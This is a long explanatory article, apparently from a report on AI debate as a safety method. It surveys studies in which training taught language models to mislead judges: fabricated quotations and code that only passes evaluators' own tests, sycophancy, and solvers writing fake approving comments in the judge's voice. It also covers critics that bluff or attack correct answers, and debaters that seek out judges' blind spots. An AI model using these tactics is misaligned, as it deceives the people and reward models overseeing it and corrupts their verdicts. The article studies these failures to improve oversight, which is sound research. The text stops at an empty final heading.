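Training can turn even an advantage of a few points into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when a model's outputs drift from those of the original model. The penalty is a weight, k, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the two models' outputs.

Suppose that the original model uses a move in a share q<sub>0</sub> of its speeches, that the trained model uses it in a share q, and that the move adds Δ to the probability of winning. If nothing else affects the reward, training looks for the q that maximises

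qΔ − k[q ln(q/q<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q<sub>0</sub>))].

The first term is the extra reward from the move, and the second is the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = q<sub>0</sub>/(1 − q<sub>0</sub>) × exp(Δ/k).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of using the move by exp(Δ/k). The next table, also an illustration, assumes a model that uses the move in 5% of its speeches before training. One column assumes the 8.6-point advantage from the detective debates, where judges were close to guessing. The other assumes four points, roughly the advantage the same move would give if the correct side won 88% of plain debates.

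| Penalty weight k | Use after training, if the move adds 8.6 points | Use after training, if it adds 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 80% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 99.7% | 74% |

The move becomes dominant when the penalty is light, even though it changes fewer than one verdict in ten, but it remains uncommon when the penalty is heavy. Strong evidence slows its spread, because a judge who is already nearly certain is harder to sway.

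Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. For any behaviour and any reward, ideal training makes the behaviour more common exactly when, among the original model's outputs, it is positively correlated with exp(reward/k). When the penalty is heavy, the behaviour spreads if outputs that show it earn more reward on average than outputs that don't. When the penalty is light, a behaviour can spread even if outputs that show it earn less on average, because a few of them earn very high rewards. Best-of-N selection, which Khan and colleagues used in place of training, amplifies behaviour in a similar way, and increasing N has a similar effect to reducing the penalty.

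The original model also has to produce the behaviour sometimes. If it uses a move worth 8.6 points in only one speech in 10,000, training with k = 0.02 raises that share to less than 1%, while k = 0.01 raises it to about 35%. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because it stops before reaching the ideal result and changes many behaviours at once. But in computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that the difference in average reward predicted which way behaviour would drift.

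### Training on human approval

The most direct evidence that models learn to mislead people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks, without a debate opponent, and had people check the outputs before and after training.

In the first task, a version of Llama 2 answered two-option questions from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its answer. It first learned to imitate the human debaters from the New York University experiment. Wen and colleagues then trained it separately with two reward models. They fitted one to human judgments of arguments collected by Khan and colleagues, and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

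In the second task, another model wrote programs. A pilot had shown that people check a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. This reward tracked the human evaluators' verdicts better than full correctness did.

The researchers then recruited 35 people to evaluate the answers and 10 students to evaluate the programs. The 35 evaluators could consult the story but had only three minutes. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

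| Task and reward | Change in human approval | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. People approved more of the outputs because the wrong ones had become more convincing. Carelessness doesn't explain the higher approval, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

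Before training, the story model often undermined its own case, for example by defending one answer and then concluding with the other. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong answer. It invented more plausible quotations and statistics, picked genuine passages that appeared to support its answer, and made subtler errors about cause and effect. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

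As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for being correct. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Fabrication and selective quotation mainly help the wrong side, so their effects would not cancel out in a debate. But debate experiments such as those by Khan and colleagues had software to check the quotations and an opponent who had read the same story, and both were missing here.

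### Whether the models had a chance to be right

The later paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* casts doubt on how much of this result would appear in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the experiment and found that the software had cut most of each story before passing it to the model. According to GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story text.

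A model in that position cannot learn to answer correctly, and its reward does not depend on correctness, but it can still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, on about 98% of questions.

They then switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both it and the Chatbot Arena reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains most of the earlier failure to improve.

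Wen's team replied in a second version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said they had hidden the story from the reward model on purpose, because real evaluators have no time to check a long text. They added that many developers shorten their inputs. The critics answered that the original paper mentioned neither choice and had presented its training setup as standard.

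The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this behaviour, but it does not refute the whole finding. People accepted the trained model's wrong answers more often, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. Their corrected model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has measured whether its wrong answers had become more persuasive. They reran the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but not the training that used human judgments of arguments. They also found shortened problems in the programming task, but did not test how much these affected the results.

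The dispute also matters for how debaters are trained. The corrected model improved because it could earn more reward by switching to the right answer. A debater assigned a wrong answer cannot switch, so it can only become more persuasive. Training with assigned sides would therefore teach a model to defend falsehoods in half of its debates. If debaters instead chose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal, they could earn more reward by choosing the true one.

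### Rewarding agreement

Human feedback can also reward a model for agreeing with people, a tendency called sycophancy. In a debate, only the side that the judge already favours can agree with the judge, so if the judge starts out wrong, sycophancy helps only the wrong side.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, other things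 being equal.

The same team ran a test that resembles a one-turn debate. They collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each, produced one answer that explained the mistake and another that convincingly agreed with it. To get the second answer, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowd workers then chose between the two answers without looking anything up. The workers did not necessarily hold the misconception, so they were judging rival arguments rather than defending their own views.

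The workers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, an earlier AI assistant, had a similar weakness. It scored the agreeing answer higher than a detailed correction on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions.

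Selecting answers with this reward model nevertheless reduced some forms of sycophancy, because it also rewarded truth. Some forms became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Training therefore won't necessarily amplify a bias in people's preferences. That depends on whether outputs that exploit the bias receive more reward overall than those that don't.

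Two studies from late 2026 support this more cautious view. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. It measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, repeated the user's opinions or flattered people who asked for advice. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the previous stage, in which models learn to imitate example answers.

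An increase of a few percentage points can still reflect a strong incentive when a behaviour is already common. One model, Tülu 3, repeated users' opinions 84.8% of the time before preference training and 92.0% afterwards, which doubles the odds. Unlike the methods proposed for debate, the training methods in this study fit the model to comparisons between existing answers, so it has little opportunity to discover a new trick by trying it on a judge.

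This study's main lesson for debate may be that a model can learn tricks by imitation. If developers first train a model to copy human debaters, as Wen's team did, it may also copy their misleading moves. Training on verdicts would then start with a larger q<sub>0</sub>.

The second study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found that the preference for agreement depends on who is judging and what they are asked to do. The study used a language model to grade answers in three collections of human comparisons. The percentages below, calculated from its results, leave out pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable.

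| Collection | Who compared the answers | How often the more agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Website users | 59% |
| Community Alignment | People from five countries, in a study of diverse values | 52% |

Much of the preference was for agreement with correct claims, which is not a mistake. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena still favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while judges in Community Alignment favoured disagreement by 2.3 points. A developer who uses human verdicts as a reward therefore can't assume that an estimate of b from one group of judges applies to another.

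### Rewarding changes of opinion

Training for persuasion can reduce accuracy even if people do not find false claims especially persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models that tried to change their minds. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

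For two open Llama models, this selection increased the change in opinion by 2.32 points. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points and added about one factual claim per conversation. By contrast, training the same models to imitate 9,000 especially persuasive conversations made their claims 4.89 points more accurate but did not significantly improve their persuasiveness.

To test whether inaccuracy itself was persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the study, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims had no additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They conclude that inaccuracy was more likely a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion.

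Shapira and colleagues found that a behaviour only has to be correlated with high reward to become more common. A debater rewarded for winning could become less accurate even if no judge prefers falsehoods. If judges like speeches full of facts, and a model makes more errors when it includes more facts, training will increase both the facts and the errors.

Both debaters can make many claims, so some of the advantage of doing so should cancel out. The errors would not cancel in the same way, because the opponent has to use words to correct each one. The political conversations had no opponent and no right answers, so we can't tell from them how a judge's accuracy would change.

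### How much an opponent changes the incentive

None of these experiments included an opponent, the feature that is supposed to make debate safer than RLHF. An opponent who exposes a misleading tactic can make it hurt the debater's chances of winning, and training would then remove the tactic.

Suppose that a move gains g points when nobody exposes it, loses h points when the opponent does, and that the opponent succeeds in a share s of debates. Its average value is

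(1 − s)g − sh,

which is negative once s exceeds g/(g + h). If exposure costs a debater three times what the move gains, the opponent has to succeed in only a quarter of debates. If the move then loses four points on average, training with k = 0.02 cuts its use from 5% to below 1%.

The value of h is probably large for lies that a quotation can disprove, because judges in the New York debates punished proven falsehoods heavily. Training a model on such verdicts would discourage checkable lies.

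For matters of style, h may be close to zero. In the detective debates, judges who spotted which side used a trick still voted for that side about half the time, so noticing a trick may remove its advantage without penalizing the side much. If exposure carries no penalty, a trick is still worth using as long as the opponent sometimes fails to expose it.

Accusations of deception can also mislead judges. In the written debate about *The Snare*, the writer defending the false answer accused the honest writer of deception. If judges cannot tell which accusations are true, training will reward both debaters for making them, and true accusations will persuade judges less.

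The opponent therefore protects the judge best against false claims that it can disprove briefly. It protects less against jargon and length, but both sides can use those, so their effects may largely cancel. Obfuscated arguments are more worrying because they help only the wrong side and the opponent can't expose them within the debate. The same is true of a selective quotation if the missing context is too long to quote.

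### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment has trained debaters on human verdicts. The existing studies each lack at least one part of that test:

| Study | Source of the reward | Opponent? | Did people judge the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Models of human judgments, or simple tests | No | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Model of changes in human opinion | No | Yes |
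| Liu and colleagues | None, the tricks were planted | Yes, but it could not answer the tricks | Yes |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | AI judge fitted to human verdicts | Yes | No |

The self-play study by Arnesen, Rein and Michael comes closest to using human verdicts as the reward. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from the debates and consultancies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, then trained debaters to win debates that it judged. The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but it may not share the weaknesses of the people it imitates.

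Debaters can discover a misleading tactic without being told to use it. In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a critic with no word limit learned to win almost every debate before an AI judge by writing at length. Length also influences human judges, at least in the written story debates, but nobody has tested whether the same critic would win before them.

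A direct test would train debaters on verdicts from one group of people and then show their debates to another. It would count how often each side used a given trick before and after training, because accuracy alone would not reveal a trick that both sides had adopted. Opponents would also need to train at the same time, because a fixed opponent might never learn to answer a new trick, and the experiment would then overstate the danger.

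## Debaters trained on an AI judge's verdicts

Training debaters takes far more verdicts than people can give, so the researchers who have done it used AI judges. One live debate at New York University took about two hours of people's time in total. In a 2026 experiment, the research group Arcadia Alignment had an AI judge score about 50,000 exchanges for each question. Kenton and colleagues, who published a training experiment at Google DeepMind in August 2026, add that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for anyone to judge quickly.

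They also expect developers to use current AI systems to judge the next generation. People would write the debate rules, audit the results and revise the rules, but would not pick the winners. If that forecast is right, these experiments test debate as it would be used in practice.

Experiments that train debaters on an AI judge's verdicts are only indirect evidence about human judges. Training doesn't reinforce tricks that work only on people, because they don't win over the AI judge. An AI judge also doesn't get tired or have a stake in the answer, and it can vote on the same debate eight times without remembering its earlier votes. Khan and colleagues had already found that persuasiveness ratings from AI judges were only a rough guide to what persuades people. Training against an AI judge can show whether having an opponent stops a model from exploiting the judge's weaknesses, but not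 which weaknesses the model would find in people.

### A judge fitted to human verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to improve a judge's accuracy by training debaters. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was wrong in half the cases.

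The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model, and argued for assigned answers to QuALITY questions. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played the debate out from both. They then trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's assigned answer.

After training, the debater beat its earlier version in 82.5% of debates, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way convinced the judge about half of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

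After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before. Consultants quoted less, and almost everything they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, while the consultants' correlated at only 0.51. This suggests that the consultants had learned quirks of the judge they trained with, while the debaters had learned to argue in ways that persuade more widely. Both judges were OpenAI models, though, so the result doesn't show that the debaters' methods would work on people.

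### A solver and a critic

Llama had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned. Kenton and colleagues instead let a model choose its own answer, as in the 2018 proposal, and trained it on competition mathematics. A debate has four steps:

1. The solver reads a question, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
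3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles and learned from both. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the questions held back for testing. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

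The critic gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one, so it argues for the wrong side whenever the solver is right. Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because after training a developer would discard everything in the debate except the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty.

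The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training the solver. In the first, the judge saw the solution without a critique. In the second, the solver earned its reward by matching the true answer, which shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. The debate and no-critique runs used the true answers only to measure progress.

### Measuring judge hacking

To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's decisions follow the truth:

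MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. The coefficient is 1 if the judge is always correct, 0 if its decisions are uncorrelated with the truth, and −1 if it is always wrong.

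The table uses invented figures for 1,000 solutions, of which 700 are right.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC | Advantage of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 630 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 84% | 0.61 | 60 points |
| Too trusting of the solver | 690 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 75% | 0.33 | 19 points |
| Too trusting of the critic | 70 of 700 | 10 of 300 | 36% | 0.11 | 7 points |
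| Accepts 90% at random | 630 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 66% | 0 | 0 points |

The random judge is 66% accurate only because most of the solutions are right. Its MCC of zero means that its decisions are uncorrelated with whether a solution is right. MCC also falls when either the solver or the critic exploits the judge, so Kenton and colleagues treat a decline during training as a sign of hacking.

The last column is the judge's acceptance rate for right answers minus its rate for wrong ones. This is the extra reward a solver gets, on average, for a right answer, and therefore its incentive to learn mathematics.

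### What training did to the solver

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Accuracy rose at first and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
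| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between an AI judge working alone and a perfect one:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is imprecise because both differences are small. If peak accuracy with a critic were 73.7%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the share would be 23%. The researchers also ran the true-answer version only once. They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at one question as independent.

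Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a decline more important than the higher peak. In a field without known answers, a developer would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

The training settings may account for part of this benefit. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly would take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower learning probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because the peak was higher too. The researchers also matched solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and found that the solver had mostly stopped improving after about 40% of the run.

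Without a critic, the solver used crude tricks, such as writing comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic approving the solver's work. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One question was about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the solver had to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon, given only that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch. The solver assumed the secretary would type letter 9 first after lunch and answered 128. But letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it in the morning, so the right answer is 704. The solver added that the critic could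 find no flaws and that the judge would follow easily, and said, "Correct. Easy win." The judge accepted the answer.

With a critic present, the solver did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, it found a lower limit for a sum and assumed that the sum could reach it. The critic explained in under 100 words that no positive numbers produce that value, and the judge rejected the solution. In another debate, the critic invented an inconsistency in a correct solution, but the judge worked through the algebra and accepted the solution.

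The researchers also told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. It did so at first, but it learned during training to answer correctly instead, because correct solutions won more votes.

### Why the critic needs a word limit

Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate in the preliminary runs. It had the advantage of adapting its attack to a finished solution, while the solver had to prepare for every objection and could not reply. It also benefited from the judge's preference for longer text. Since the critic earned its reward by getting solutions rejected, training reinforced whatever length and tone led to rejection, even when the solution was correct.

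Accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, a right answer earns the solver little more than a wrong one, as in the third row of the table of invented judges, so the solver has little to learn from.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly under all three limits.

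The limit removed one way of exploiting the judge but not the incentive to find others. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps that the solver had really skipped, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a question meant real or complex numbers. With 150 words to use, it became more aggressive, wrote in bold type and occasionally dominated the debates. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

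Limiting the critic to 150 words also has a drawback, because some errors take longer to explain. The solver's solution had no word limit, so the solver could hide a mistake in a long argument that the critic had no room to refute. This drawback may be less apparent on competition problems, where one short remark can often expose a wrong step. The experiment did not measure how many sound objections the limit cut off.

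### Better solutions despite spurious objections

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a similar experiment that another group ran at about the same time. The solver in that experiment also improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge by using harsh language to call sound solutions incomplete or inadequate, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke last, it learned to agree with the solver at first and then attack the solution in its final speech.

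A solver can keep improving under a judge that trusts the critic too much, as long as right answers do slightly better than wrong ones. In the invented example, this judge rejects 90% of right answers and 97% of wrong ones. Many training methods compare a model's attempts at the same question with each other. The difference in reward between right and wrong attempts therefore matters more than a low average reward, and the solver stops learning if that difference disappears.

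The other group's model could already solve most of its questions when training began, and the judge could already assess many of the answers. Kenton and colleagues think this led the group to weaken the model artificially by cutting its reasoning to 768 tokens. In their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues used harder questions and more capable models, and trained all of the model's parameters.

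They also limited critiques to 150 words, while the other group's critic could write several hundred. The limit is the most likely reason for the better result, because their own critic dominated without one. But no experiment has changed these features one at a time.

### Whether the critic has to train

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train alongside the solver. In their preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn, debate worked no better than the judge alone. Arcadia Alignment found almost the opposite with best-of-N selection.

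The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model estimated the probability that each solution was correct. The researchers could then simulate a more persuasive solver by picking the solution with the highest estimate, and a more persuasive critic by picking the critique that lowered the estimate most.

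On ten programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge favored raised their win rate but lowered the share that were correct. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this drop, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. Using the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one changed accuracy by no more than the margin of error. The results for critics were similar on visual puzzles and formal proofs, although rebuttals reduced accuracy on the proofs.

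These findings may be compatible, because best-of-N selection works on one question at a time and cannot discover a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks carry over easily to new questions. When they trained models on only a fifth of their questions, the ability to persuade the judge carried over better than the mathematical skill that models learned from true answers. A fixed critic may be enough against mild selection but fail once the solver has had time to learn how it responds.

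One example from Arcadia Alignment shows how little the judge checked. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. After a weak critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique claimed that in one small case the formula gives 6 and the right value is 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was indeed wrong, but the judge reached that verdict because of a false number. The right value is 5, because the case is a line of three points with the walk starting in the middle, and the walk takes one step to reach one end and an average of four more to reach the other.

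### Convincing without an opponent

The damage can be much worse when nobody argues against the solver. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer primary-school maths questions, judge its own answers and train on those judgements. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

The new errors also fooled models that had played no part in the training. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers before the debaters were trained and 57% afterwards, and a Gemma judge's rate rose from 76% to 92%. Even a panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

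The gap between acceptance and accuracy was this large partly because Zhou had stopped the model from reasoning before it answered. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so a model that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points. When the models could reason, they were right 76% to 88% of the time and the gap was 9 to 13 points.

Zhou found that the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before assessing the solver's. It accepted 72% when it was told to recompute the answer but didn't have to commit to one first. This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these questions when it reasoned. On programming problems, a smaller judge did slightly worse when it committed first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy is therefore least useful for the questions debate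 is meant for, which are those the judge can't answer.

### When the judge checks the critic

A critic helps only if the judge makes good use of what it says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training them. Their critic was free to agree with the solution, and in the comparison condition, consultancy, the solver defended its answer alone. The researchers also read a sample of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the solution or merely summarised the speeches. The accuracy figures come from their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

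| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge accuracy with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +10.9 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +10.8 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +7.6 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.3 points | 82% | 31% |
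| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | +0.6 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate significantly improved accuracy in the first three pairs but not in the last two. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to rely on. The two conditions always occurred together, so these five pairs cannot show whether either alone would be enough.

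Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. The larger Qwen judge scored 0.88 on a measure of correct labelling when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which explains some of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without scrutiny.

A critic that can identify the right answer may also struggle to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic. It quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. They suggest that the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

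Rebuttals mattered in only one of these two studies. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing to the critic's first statement. Kenton and colleagues found the same with their usual judge, but rebuttals helped when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words. The critic then bluffed, inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the stronger judge's level, although the solver replied partly with capital letters and accusations. The solver has less to rebut when the critic can agree with it, as in the study by Elasky and colleagues, than when the critic has learned to bluff.

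### Which findings may apply to people

The critic would have the same incentive to object to everything if the judges were human, because that incentive comes from the scoring rule. It would also still have the advantage of seeing the solution before attacking it. People tend to favour the side that says more, as the detective-story debates suggested, so a critic with no length limit might learn to write at length for them too. But people also skim, so a very long critique might lose them instead of persuading them. Many judges in the one-turn written debates seem to have hardly read the arguments.

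Human judges probably rubber-stamp arguments too, and the problem could be worse with them. A person who cannot follow the mathematics has little choice but to trust someone, and checking takes a person far more effort than it takes a model.

The solver's most successful trick, writing comments in the judge's voice, probably would not work on people. A language model reads the solution and its own instructions as one stream of text, so such comments can influence it. A person would be more likely to notice that the solver had written the praise itself. People also learn from experience, as the judges in New York did when they discovered GPT-4's habits, whereas the AI judges in these training runs never changed.

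That difference may matter less than it seems, because a reward model fitted to human verdicts also stays fixed until someone updates it. A debater could exploit its errors for thousands of rounds before any person saw the results. The training runs with a fixed AI judge are fairly direct evidence about this risk, even if debaters would learn different tricks against a reward model.

These experiments provide the least evidence about questions on which people already hold opinions. Kenton and colleagues' AI judge could often solve a competition problem on its own and had no reason to favor one answer over another. None of the experiments tested whether a trained debater would learn to tell judges what they already believe.

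## Protocols designed for judges who err in predictable ways

A judge can get a question wrong through a lapse of attention, or because the question misleads nearly everyone. The usual remedy, asking more judges and taking the majority verdict, corrects only lapses. If three judges each slip at random on 2% of questions, their majority verdict is wrong about 0.12% of the time. If the same 2% of questions mislead every judge, the majority is wrong 2% of the time, however many judges vote.

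### When the debaters choose the question

Debate makes predictable errors more dangerous because the debaters influence which question the judge has to answer. In the recursive debates that theorists study, the debaters break an argument into smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. A debater defending a false answer has to include a false claim somewhere, but can choose where to put it. The opponent can find and challenge that claim and still lose if people reliably believe it.

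Suppose people always get 2% of questions wrong, and these blind spots are scattered at random. If the debater arguing the wrong side can build the false argument in N ways, each leading to a different final question, the chance that at least one of those questions is a blind spot is 1 − 0.98<sup>N</sup>.

| Final questions to choose from | Wrong verdicts if errors are random | Chance of a blind spot to exploit |
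|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% |
| 100 | 2% | 87% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% |

The debater can't exploit the judge's random mistakes because it can't predict them. In the last column, we assume the debater knows the judge's blind spots, which it could learn from training on verdicts.

Honest arguments are vulnerable too. If people wrongly reject 2% of true claims, a sound 100-step argument has an 87% chance of containing at least one step that an opponent could attack successfully.

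### What the safety case assumes about people

The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets out what a developer would have to show before trusting an AI research agent trained by debate. One required claim is that an agent playing the debate game almost optimally makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases. This follows only if correct answers tend to win, so the sketch assumes "good human input", meaning that human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions judges actually receive.

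This is a stronger condition than being right about most questions, because the questions that judges receive depend on what the debaters do. Buhl and colleagues try to make the condition easier to meet by restricting the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as how a program should store context for reuse. They exclude value judgments and expect less systematic bias on the remaining questions. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

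In an online comment, Buhl, writing as marie db, gives reasons to expect debate to get better human input than direct supervision does. Evaluating an argument is plausibly easier than producing one, and a judge in a recursive debate assesses a single subclaim instead of the whole dispute. The debaters pick the subclaim they are most likely to win on. If the judge is reliable, this will be one where the opponent has made a real mistake, but if the judge errs in predictable ways, it may be one that the judge will get wrong.

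*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Even a single step can be hard to judge without its context.

The UK AI Security Institute treats the problem as unsolved. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, includes the question of how to design evaluations that reduce the effect of people's biases, limited attention and moral blind spots on training.

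### Letting a debater overrule some answers

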